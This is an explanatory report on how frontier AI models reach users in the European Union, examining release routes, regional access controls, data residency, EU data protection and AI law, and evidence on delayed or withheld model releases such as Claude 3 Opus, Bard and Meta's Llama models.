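# Access to frontier AI models in the European Union: release decisions, regulation and actual use

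## How a frontier model reaches users in the EU

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build many of these models. They have sometimes released a model later in the European Union than in the United States, kept it out of the EU, or offered it only to organisations they had approved. This section examines whether people in the EU go without a model when its developer does not release it there.

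People reach a frontier model through several routes, each with its own contract and technical controls, and a company can open one route while keeping another closed. Anthropic did this in March 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, which then ranked as the highest-performing model in the world. The API, the interface through which other software calls a model, opened in the EU on the same day as in the United States, so EU developers could build Claude 3 Opus into their programs immediately. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, records that the model did not reach Anthropic's own web app in the EU until May, 71 days after the American launch. The study found that 11% of 375 model releases were late or missing in the EU.

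### The routes

The most familiar route is a chatbot app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, on the web or on a phone. The model's developer also runs the app and decides country by country who may open an account.

Developers and researchers mostly use the API. Their own code sends text to the laboratory's servers and gets the model's answer back, and they usually pay by the amount of text. OpenAI keeps separate country lists for ChatGPT and its API, so the two may differ. Even where the API is available, its terms can vary by region. The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* requires developers to use the paid service for apps they offer to users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

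Large organisations often prefer a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, which rents out models from several laboratories alongside ordinary computing. They can use an existing contract, budget and security set-up, but may have fewer models to choose from. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes the two versions of the service that Anthropic offered when it put Claude on Foundry for general use in mid-2026. One ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud and began with two models, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. The other ran on Anthropic's side, for customers who needed the full set of features or a model that Azure did not yet have. Capacity can still be hard to get even when a service is open to everyone. Customers quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) complained that they had to request it through a form and hope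 for approval.

Many people use a frontier model through a product from a downstream company, which builds someone else's model into its own software. For these users, a default setting can matter as much as a release date. Microsoft offers Claude models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and switches them on by default for most commercial customers. In the EU, it leaves them off until the customer's administrator turns them on. Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint has a separate setting for Claude, which is on by default for EU organisations that joined after 25 March 2026. Whether EU office workers have Claude in these apps may therefore depend on when their employer opened its account.

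The last route is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model on their own machines without going through the developer, which cannot recall the downloaded copies.

### Model, product and trusted access

A headline that an AI system "is not available in Europe" may refer to a model, a product or a trusted access programme, and the consequences for Europeans differ considerably among the three.

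A model is the trained system itself, while a product is something a company builds around a model, with its own interface, features and accounts. Meta's decision in July 2024 covered a model. It announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, able to handle images and sound as well as text, "but not in the EU", as ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported. Google held back a product, the chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini. According to Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026), Google launched Bard in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023 and had extended it to 180 countries and territories by May, but held it back in the EU while the Irish data protection authority raised privacy concerns. Surfshark sells VPN software, so it has a commercial interest in stories about blocked services. When a company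 holds back a product, the underlying model may still be on sale through another route, as Claude 3 Opus was.

Under a trusted access programme, a company releases a model only to organisations that it or a government has approved. GovAI lists Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as examples from the first five months of 2026. It found no publicly released model that was late or missing in the EU during that period. Ordinary users in the United States cannot get trusted access models either, so a European's lack of access is not necessarily due to a regional restriction. It is more useful to compare which organisations were approved and when. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, according to LaCasse, a writer at the privacy association IAPP. The EU got access to Anthropic's strongest model in September,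 according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

### How a company restricts access by region

Governments sometimes block a service themselves, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT for nearly a month in 2023. More often the company restricts access, usually starting with a list of supported countries. OpenAI publishes no list of excluded countries, but it treats any country missing from its API list as unsupported, and customers who use the API there, or offer it to others there, risk losing their accounts. Such a list does not itself block access, and it applies to a whole service. EU countries such as Austria and Belgium are on OpenAI's lists, so OpenAI would need another control to withhold a single model or feature from them.

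Companies enforce country restrictions partly through location checks. A service can estimate a user's country from their internet connection and refuse the request, but this is a poor guide to where a person lives or works. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while they travel, and that the error may persist after they get home. Location checks will also wrongly admit some users. They stop casual use well enough, which may be all a company needs for a consumer launch.

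Payment method is a second signal of a user's location. OpenAI blocks customers whose payment method comes from outside its supported countries. A bank or card issuer is harder to change than an internet connection, but this check doesn't cover free accounts, and a multinational firm may pay from somewhere far from the person using the model.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business document for their customers. All four tie API requests to an authenticated account and keep records that link the two. Ansari distinguishes this from the full customer checks that banks must carry out. Anthropic, for instance, collects identity documents or biometric data only in defined circumstances. The paper also rates each control against twelve combinations of who might try to defeat it and how capable they are. Account identity is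 relevant to six of them, and Ansari judges it adequate in two, partly effective in two and inadequate in two. Approving customers one by one does slightly better, with three rated adequate, two partly effective and one inadequate. These are one researcher's judgements, but it is plausible that such controls work on cooperative customers and weaken against more capable adversaries.

Contract terms can exclude customers that a location check would miss, because the terms can depend on who owns a company. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region, wherever that organisation operates. The rule targeted China, and the EU is a supported region. Anthropic's terms already prohibited use from unsupported regions, but it acknowledged that companies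 based there had kept using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Any such contract lets the seller close an account or sue, but only after someone discovers the breach.

The developer of an open-weight model sets the terms of use in a licence and has no user account to close if someone breaks them. When Meta announced its plans for multimodal Llama in 2024, The Decoder reported that services built on the model outside Europe might also be unavailable in the EU. The terms Meta attached to Llama 3.2 that autumn were narrower. Meta withheld the rights to the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but exempted end users of products that contain the models. A person living in Madrid could therefore lawfully use an American app that contained the model, but not run the model at home. Such terms strongly constrain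 large companies with legal departments but have little practical effect on a private person who has a copy of the file.

### Where the computing happens

Regional processing determines where a model runs but not who may use it. Customers often ask for it. A bank or hospital, for example, may have rules that require its data to stay in Europe, in which case it cannot use a model that is sold there but might run on servers elsewhere.

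Cloud companies offer several levels of control over where data is processed. On Foundry, Microsoft keeps stored data in the geography the customer chooses, but the location of inference (running the model to produce an answer) depends on the deployment type. A "global" deployment may run inference in any Azure region that has the model, a "data zone" deployment keeps it within the United States or within the EU, and a "regional" deployment keeps it in a single region.

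Deploying a model in Europe therefore does not guarantee that data is processed there. When Claude became generally available on Foundry, customers could use a deployment in Sweden, but it was of the global type, so inference could take place in the United States. InfoQ quoted a Reddit user who said that a large Dutch bank had refused Claude on Foundry for this reason. This is one anonymous account, but several named IT managers raised the same concern, and some pointed out that OpenAI's models on Azure already came with EU processing. Anthropic described the position in November 2026 in *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* and, for its own API, in *Data residency*. The Copilot entry below reflects Microsoft's documentation as of June 2026.

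| Route to Claude | Can an EU customer keep inference in Europe? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | No. The options are "us" and "global", and stored data stays in the United States |
| Amazon Bedrock | Yes |
| Google Vertex AI | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not yet ("coming soon") |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | No such guarantee; Claude falls outside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary |

Li, a Google engineer, announced Vertex AI endpoints that spread requests for Claude across several regions while keeping them inside the EU, so customers don't have to choose a single data centre.

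The gap can also open and close with each new model. Microsoft launched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Foundry with global and US data zone deployments, with the US zone priced 10% higher, and announced no EU zone. The reseller EUrouter now lists the later GPT-6.2 Astra under the EU zone in *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)*. In such cases, a European firm with strict data rules gets access late, even though the model counts as available in Europe from the first day.

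The customer gets an assurance from the company. Ansari points out that the available records show the region in which a service accepted and routed a request, but do not prove which physical machine processed it.

### The laws behind the decisions

Companies and outsiders repeatedly cite four bodies of law to explain why a model is late or missing in the EU.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data, including personal data in a model's training material and in what users type into a chatbot. National data protection authorities enforce it and can order a company to stop processing data or fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main EU base, which is why Ireland's Data Protection Commission has so much influence over Google and Meta.

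The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many systems. The rules apply to the provider, the company legally responsible for the model. Most of the provider's duties begin when it places the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

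The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to very large platform companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among other things, gatekeepers must let rivals' products work with parts of their platforms. The Commission enforces the rules. The DMA tends to affect products more than models. In June 2024, for example, Apple cited the DMA when it held back its Apple Intelligence features from EU users.

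US export controls allow the government to require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, administers and enforces most of the controls that matter for AI. According to GovAI, these controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Claude Fable, which had been on general sale, and the trusted access version of Mythos. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described the reaction that June as a rush towards "sovereign AI", meaning systems a country can run without depending on a foreign supplier.

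## How often models have come late to the EU or not at all

The 11% figure comes from the fullest count of late and missing releases so far, which GovAI published in June 2026. Its researchers listed 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

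### What the researchers counted

A release counts as late if it reached the EU or the UK after launching in the United States, and as missing if it never arrived. The count excludes trusted access models.

| GovAI's results | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Late or missing, Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days for one model's web app | None |
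| Public models late or missing, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases in all. That total must be the sum of the EU cases (11% of 375, or about 41) and the UK cases (7%, or about 26), with any model that came late to both counted twice. The EU alone therefore had about 41 cases in eight years, or roughly five a year.

Meta considerably raises the average share of releases that were late or absent in the EU. If it had made a quarter of the 375 releases, for example, only about 6% of the other three companies' combined releases would have been late or absent there. Even at the height of its dispute with European regulators in July 2024, when Meta announced that it would keep multimodal models out of the EU, it still released its new text-only family, Llama 3.1, there, as *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reported. Across the data, models that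 handle images, audio or live video also seem to have faced greater barriers than text models.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation, mostly data protection law. In nine cases it found another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The other three cases fall into neither group.

Some press coverage conflated these results. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute) reported that EU data protection rules were stalling AI adoption and had left 11% of releases delayed or blocked. But the 11% includes models that came late for other reasons. If the 82% share holds for the EU alone, regulation of all kinds was the main cause of delay or blocking for about 9% of releases. The study also measured release timing rather than adoption, and people may have used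 something else in the meantime or found a way round the restriction.

### The Claude 3 Opus delay

To check whether Europe had missed the best models, the researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The UK never waited for the model at the top of this index, while the EU waited once, for Claude 3 Opus in the spring of 2024, and that delay applied only to Anthropic's own app.

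The Irish Times' *Anthropic launches its Claude assistant in Europe* (2024) reported that Anthropic opened the web app, the iPhone app and a plan for business teams to European users on 14 May. Until then, according to The Decoder, people in the EU could reach Claude only through the API or by using a VPN, which hides where a user is. So the restriction applied to the app, whichever model ran in it, and not to Opus in particular. The 71 days run from the launch of Opus to the end of that older restriction. If Anthropic had launched Opus three months later, there would have been no delay, although Europeans would have waited just as long for the app.

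The number of people who missed out on Opus itself was probably modest. Even after the European launch, app users needed a Claude Pro subscription for Opus, which cost €18 a month plus VAT according to Data Phoenix. Everyone else had been waiting for the free version of Claude. Before the launch, developers could have offered Opus to European customers in their own chatbots.

Public sources suggest a cause for the delay in this case but do not establish it. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* repeated media reports that attributed the app's absence to strict data protection rules. The Decoder noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy at the same time as the launch, making its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data. This change is consistent with data protection law having delayed the launch, but any company entering the European market would do the same,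 whatever had kept it away.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. For models without this ability, such as Claude 3 Opus, the pace was 6 points a year, so Opus's 71-day delay amounted to roughly one point of progress. At the faster pace, the same delay would amount to nearly three points, slightly more than the gap between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which held the record one after the other in 2025. Those two models came out sixteen days apart, so a ten-week delay could now easily last longer than a model holds the record.

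### Weighing the figures

The 11% counts every release equally, whether millions of people wanted it or hardly anyone did. According to Markeviciute, John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design and apply AI rules. An unweighted share is a poor guide for that purpose because it doesn't show how much the delays affect people. Only the comparison of top-ranked models takes quality into account, and it found a delay for just one model, on one route, for ten weeks in eight years. But this comparison understates the effect of delays, since a model can be very useful without being the best in the world. Meta's multimodal Llama models, for instance, mattered to people who wanted to run such a system on their own machines, whatever the models' rank.

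The 41 or so European cases probably also result from a smaller number of decisions. While the Claude app was closed to the EU, every new model Anthropic added to it would arrive there late. Meta's July 2024 announcement likewise covered future multimodal models, not just one. Counting decisions rather than models would better measure how often companies choose to delay or withhold models in Europe.

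A single release date can also hide differences in when users get access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, recommends tracking four milestones for each model: its announcement, its availability as a hosted service, the publication of its weights (the downloadable parameters), and when a particular kind of user can deploy it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and offered it as a hosted service immediately, but published the weights eleven days later, so laboratories that needed to run the model themselves had to wait. Similar records for each region would have shown that Claude 3 Opus was on time for some users and 71 days late for others.

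Meta's Muse Spark was on time if a study counts only the model, but late if it counts the features built on the model or Meta's smart glasses. Meta released it in April 2026, within the five months in which GovAI found no public model late. The model was available from the first day in the Meta AI app and on its website, wherever Meta offered them, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026). The new features started in the United States, and Meta promised them to more countries "in the coming weeks" in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). In May, the company began bringing the model to its smart glasses in the United States and Canada. Both ways of counting are defensible, but counting only the model is better for a study of models. It also explains why such a study can find no delays while Europeans complain about missing features.

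The causes are harder to check, because outsiders have to rely on company statements, terms of service and press reports. Companies that want a law changed have a reason to blame it, and few like to admit that they were short of chips. Regulation would still be the main cause of most of the 68 cases unless at least 22 of the 56 attributed to it were wrong. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce that many errors. A bias shared by the sources could produce more errors than random mistakes, because it would push many of the judgements in the same direction.

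The comparison with the UK is a partial check because the two markets have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI attributes the higher European rate to tougher enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. Language could instead explain some of the gap, because a model that works well only in English is ready for the UK before it is ready for most of the EU. GovAI lists language support among the non-regulatory causes, but those causes account for only nine cases in total, so language cannot explain much of the gap unless GovAI misjudged a fair number of the other cases.

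It is unclear whether including the missing companies would raise or lower the percentage. Fortune (2025) listed Microsoft's Copilot, Apple's AI features and OpenAI's video tool Sora among late European launches. Sora was then unavailable in both the EU and the UK. Most items on that list are products rather than models, so adding them would change what the percentage measures. Adding Chinese open-weight models would probably lower it. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone, including people in Europe, use and share the model.

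GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay or non-release. But the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models had applied for only ten months of the eight years in the dataset, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. A company unsure whether it complied had little to fear from releasing anyway. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

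When enforcement began in August, some of the training data summaries that the Act requires providers to publish were still missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* also found gaps in many of the published summaries, so the Commission has something to enforce. Data ending in May 2026 cannot show whether it will enforce the rules strictly enough to make companies hold models back.

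### Why delays became rarer

Delays and non-releases generally declined over the eight years. GovAI suggests two reasons. The companies grew from research organisations into commercial ones, with established compliance teams and more to gain from selling everywhere. Regulators also made it clearer how data protection law applies to language models.

The overall rate may also have fallen because the mix of companies changed. Meta, which had the worst record, spent nine months rebuilding its AI technology before it released Muse Spark, the first model of a new series. If Meta accounted for a smaller share of recent releases, the rate would have fallen even if no company had changed its behaviour. Yearly figures for each company would show whether this happened.

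The absence of late or missing releases in the first five months of 2026 is encouraging, but the period is short. The four companies averaged about four releases a month over the eight years, which would mean about twenty in five months. If each release had an 11% chance of being late or missing, there would be about a one in ten chance that all twenty arrived on time. With thirty releases, which is plausible given how quickly new models now appear, the chance falls to about 3%. These calculations treat each release as independent, but one decision can hold up several models at once, so the true chances are somewhat higher. Still, together with the longer decline, this makes it reasonable to think that the underlying rate in early 2026 was well below 11%.

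### The record since June 2026

Nobody seems to have extended the count beyond May, so the evidence for the newest models is patchier. It is clearest for Meta, whose clean record did not last.

In July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and opened an API to the public for the first time. The public preview was for developers in the United States (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*, 2026). The model was also available in the Meta AI app and on its website (The Star, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.1 with preview open to developers*, 2026). The restriction applied to developers rather than app users, the reverse of the Claude 3 Opus case. By the study's criteria this looks like a new delay, though a strict coder might wait for the full release before counting it.

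European developers mainly missed out on a low price. Meta charged $4.25 per million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies bill) for the model's output. *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Developers in the EU could still buy these models or ones cheaper than Meta's, including Claude Haiku 4.5. But for an application that sends millions of requests, a capable model at Meta's price could decide whether the business was viable.

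Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model at the time, on 12 October. Developers could use it through the same API and through Muse Code, Meta's coding tool (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If the API was still limited to the United States by then, European developers could not use it to reach the model. Meta also planned to put Muse Wonder into the paid tier of its Muse agent, an assistant that carries out tasks such as bookings. The agent opened in the United States on 8 September and in the EU on 7 December, two weeks after the UK (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*). This 90-day delay applied to a product rather than a model, but it meant that European consumers could not get Muse Wonder through the agent for at least the first eight weeks after the model's release. Open weights would have given Europeans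 another way to use the model, but at launch Meta had not said whether it would publish them.

OpenAI's record appears better. It limited the initial release of GPT-5.6, then opened the model to the public on 9 July. European firms could also buy the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra through Microsoft's cloud, though this is little evidence of when the models reached ChatGPT users in the EU.

There is no comparable evidence on European release dates for Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies routinely sell their models in the EU, so these models probably launched there at the same time as elsewhere, but this is unconfirmed. A count of late releases also misses models that reach Europe on time but are later withdrawn. Anthropic withdrew an earlier Fable model in June because of American export controls, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* later reported that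 the restrictions had been lifted.

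## How data protection law delayed releases

The GDPR can delay the release of a language model because developers use personal data both to train the model and to run it, and they must be able to justify each use. GovAI identifies training on personal data as the main difficulty. The GDPR does not mention language models, and a company does not need a permit from a data protection authority to launch one.

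### Where the GDPR meets a language model

Much training text comes from the web, where people post their names, opinions, addresses and accounts of their illnesses. Collecting this text and training on it both count as processing personal data, so the developer needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases. Consent is impractical for scraped text because the developer cannot ask everyone who appears in it. A contract cannot be the basis for people who never agreed to one. That mostly leaves "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use personal data without consent if it passes a three-part test.

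The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, applied this test to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must first name an interest that is lawful, specific and real, and building a chatbot can qualify. It must then show that it needs the data, that no less intrusive method would work, and that the amount is proportionate. It must also weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned, which is the hardest step to predict because the result depends on the circumstances. Authorities can consider whether people could reasonably have expected the use, given where they posted, which privacy settings the site offered and whether they had any relationship with the company. Someone who posted on a public forum in 2009 probably did not expect to help train a chatbot, but the use of one comment among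 billions may also affect its writer very little.

Sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, needs a further justification. The EU's Court of Justice has held that if a company collects a mixed set of data in bulk and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item makes processing the whole set unlawful unless an exception applies. Publicly available information qualifies for an exception on that ground only if the person it concerns meant to make it public. Read literally, the ruling could make almost any web-scale training set unlawful. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) repeated the ruling in its opinion but left sensitive data out of its analysis.

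People can also object to the use of their data, and in many cases demand its erasure. A developer can delete a forum post from a dataset, but has no practical way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* therefore calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training. People need to object before training starts, so a company that takes the right seriously has to announce its plans and wait for responses.

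A trained model may contain personal data. The EDPB says that such data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining the data from it, through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions, is insignificant. If a model fails this standard, running it also counts as processing personal data. A company that deploys it should then check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, so a legal problem in training can also affect the developer's customers.

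Users' conversations raise separate data protection issues. The operator of a consumer chatbot decides how long to keep conversations, whether to train on them and how to keep children out, and it is responsible for those decisions. When a business builds a product on the API, the business usually makes these decisions and the laboratory follows its instructions. This may partly explain why Anthropic opened its API in the EU before its app.

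### Why images, audio and live video are harder

Developers can remove many names and telephone numbers from text. But photographs identify people by their faces, often including strangers in the background, and blurring every face would make the pictures less useful for training. Pictures can also show a wheelchair, a headscarf or a political rally, which may bring in the rules on sensitive data. Voices identify people too. According to the EDPB, some models cannot be anonymous, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

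Live video also captures people who have no dealings with the company. If someone asks an assistant in their smart glasses about a street scene, passers-by have no chance to read a privacy notice or object. ITPro reported that Meta planned to use its multimodal models in its Ray-Ban glasses.

Some American states also make such products difficult to release. In October 2024 Meta left the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois out of a test of facial recognition for identity checks, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Texas and Illinois have their own biometric privacy laws.

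### How enforcement causes delay

For most large American AI companies the lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Companies cannot fully rely on its approval, because the other national authorities see its draft decisions in cross-border cases and have four weeks to object. If the DPC rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States. It had not wanted to impose a fine, but other authorities objected and the Board required one.

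Any national authority can also take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. A company without an EU base has no lead authority, so each national regulator can act against it directly.

The maximum fine of 4% of turnover would have exceeded $6 billion for Meta in 2024. An order to stop processing can be worse, because it may force a company to withdraw a product that people already use. A company unsure of its legal position therefore has good reason to show the authority its plans and delay the launch until the authority has no more questions. These informal talks leave few public records, so it is hard to tell how much of a delay the regulator caused.

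### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In the first major intervention, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued a formal order on 30 March 2023 that temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. OpenAI had no EU base at the time, so the Garante did not have to go through the Irish regulator.

Italy's data protection authority found no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model, as Security Affairs' *Italy's Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* reported. The authority also objected that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data. According to WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023), it was also concerned that OpenAI had no system to keep minors out and that a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats.

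The order restricted data processing and did not ban ChatGPT by name. But OpenAI could not answer Italian users' questions without processing their data, so it blocked access in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but it responded sooner. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* records a meeting on 5 April and letters on the next two days, in which OpenAI offered to cooperate and asked the authority to revoke the order.

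In *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, the Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its conditions. OpenAI had to explain its processing, let users and non-users exercise their rights, and correct the legal basis for training on users' data. The authority rejected the argument that training was necessary to fulfil a contract with users, but allowed OpenAI to rely on consent or legitimate interests. It gave the company longer to introduce proper age checks. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

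OpenAI brought ChatGPT back by changing its notices, forms and legal grounds, without having to retrain the model or remove anyone's data from it. This suggests that OpenAI could have made the changes before the order. The Garante continued its investigation, so the service's return did not settle whether the original training had been lawful.

### Google's Bard

Google delayed Bard's EU launch without being ordered to. It launched Bard in the United States and the UK on 21 March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU in mid-June. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) then said that Google had given it neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment, the written analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. Google postponed the launch and opened Bard in the EU on 13 July, after giving users more information and more control over their data. It also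 agreed to report to the DPC after three months.

Europeans waited 114 days for Bard, but the DPC's public intervention accounts for only about the last month. Google had chosen to leave the EU out for the first twelve weeks, perhaps because it expected trouble with regulators, especially after the Italian order, or because it wanted to start with English. Bard's wait still shows that missing paperwork can postpone a launch.

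### Meta's pause and return

In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts by European Facebook and Instagram users. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries and asked for urgent action. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked Meta to wait, and in June Meta paused the training and postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI. Meta complained that it had told regulators about its plans in advance, and argued that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", ITPro reported.

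The DPC's request concerned training on European users' data, and Meta chose to tie the assistant's release to it. When Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025, about eighteen months after its US launch, Meta had not trained its model on that data. The company could probably have launched a similar version earlier if it had been willing to accept a weaker product.

In July 2024, Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for its decision to withhold multimodal Llama from the EU. It did not name a specific rule but, according to ITPro, suggested that the GDPR itself was less of a problem than the time regulators took to interpret it. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* discussed the announcement alongside the AI Act's new deadlines, but also noted that Meta had just paused its generative AI tools in Brazil over data protection.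 Meta's dispute with regulators over training data therefore extended beyond Europe.

EU law probably did not rule out models that could interpret images. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already selling them in the EU, and the French company Mistral published the weights of one, Pixtral, in September 2024. Meta may have faced more risk because it had a huge store of family photographs and an open dispute with its lead data protection authority. That explanation is plausible, but Meta never gave enough detail for outsiders to test it.

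Meta resumed its training plans in April 2025. It notified European users, offered them a form to object, and began training on 27 May. However, the licence for Llama 4, also released in April, still withheld the multimodal models from EU companies and residents.

### What became clearer

Two decisions made Meta's return easier. The first was the EDPB's opinion of December 2024, which Ireland had requested that September, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB confirmed that companies could use legitimate interests as the legal basis for both training and running a model. It also said that unlawful training need not make later use unlawful if the developer had made the model truly anonymous.

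The opinion left much to case-by-case judgement. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird welcomed the confirmation in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, but wrote that companies were only "partway" to practical solutions. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, writes in *Digital Regulation* that legitimate interests are often difficult to rely on in practice, even though the authorities accept them in principle.

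The second decision came from the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta began training. The court refused a request from a consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, to stop the training. It found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, and gave weight to the fact that Meta would use only public posts by adults, had informed them and let them object. It also reasoned that the ban on processing sensitive data about third parties would take effect only once the person concerned asked for removal, which is much easier for developers to comply with than a literal reading of the ban. The Hamburg data protection authority then dropped the urgent measures it had been considering against Meta.

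The ruling's reach is limited. It was an interim decision by one German court, based on a preliminary examination, and it concerned a company training on its own users' posts. Meta could notify those users, whereas a laboratory that scrapes the open web usually has no way to contact the people whose data it collects.

### The same law in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, yet several products arrived there first.

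| Product | UK launch | EU launch |
|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | early October 2024 | late October 2024 |
| Meta AI | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Multimodal Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Withheld |

OpenAI reportedly blamed the AI Act for the delay to its voice product, but the law firm Taylor Wessing could not see how the relevant rule, a ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools, applied to it. The other three cases had more to do with data protection.

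Regulatory practice seems to explain much of the difference between the UK and the EU, and GovAI also suggests this. The UK has one data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and no foreign regulator can object to its decisions. After Meta paused training in both the UK and the EU in 2024, it talked to the ICO and resumed in the UK within months. Taylor Wessing describes the ICO as monitoring Meta without having required it to stop. In the EU, Meta waited for the EDPB's opinion and then for the DPC to review its revised plans.

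The UK's faster launch suggests that Europe could have had fewer delays without weakening the law's text. It does not prove that the UK struck the better balance, since the ICO may have tolerated uses of data that a court would reject.

### Whether companies had a lawful route

Regulators and privacy groups respond to the complaint that the rules were unpredictable by saying that companies had lawful options all along. In April 2023, more than a year before Meta called the rules unpredictable, the Garante named two acceptable legal bases for training on users' data. Meta could also have asked its users for consent, as noyb urged, although many would presumably have refused. Every service that regulators delayed in these cases eventually launched after fairly modest changes.

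The companies' complaint still had some merit in mid-2024, because a legal basis that one national authority accepts is of limited use if another can challenge it. Ireland acknowledged in its request to the EDPB that the authorities had no common position. The Board answered in under fifteen weeks. Any national authority or the Commission could have asked the same questions soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but nobody did for almost two years. This delay is the strongest part of the companies' case. Their case is weaker for the period since 2025, except on sensitive data, where the law remains unsettled.

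### The proposed amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI, subject to conditions. Pseudonymised data (data with names and similar identifiers replaced) would no longer count as personal for anyone unable to identify the people it describes. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarises both changes.

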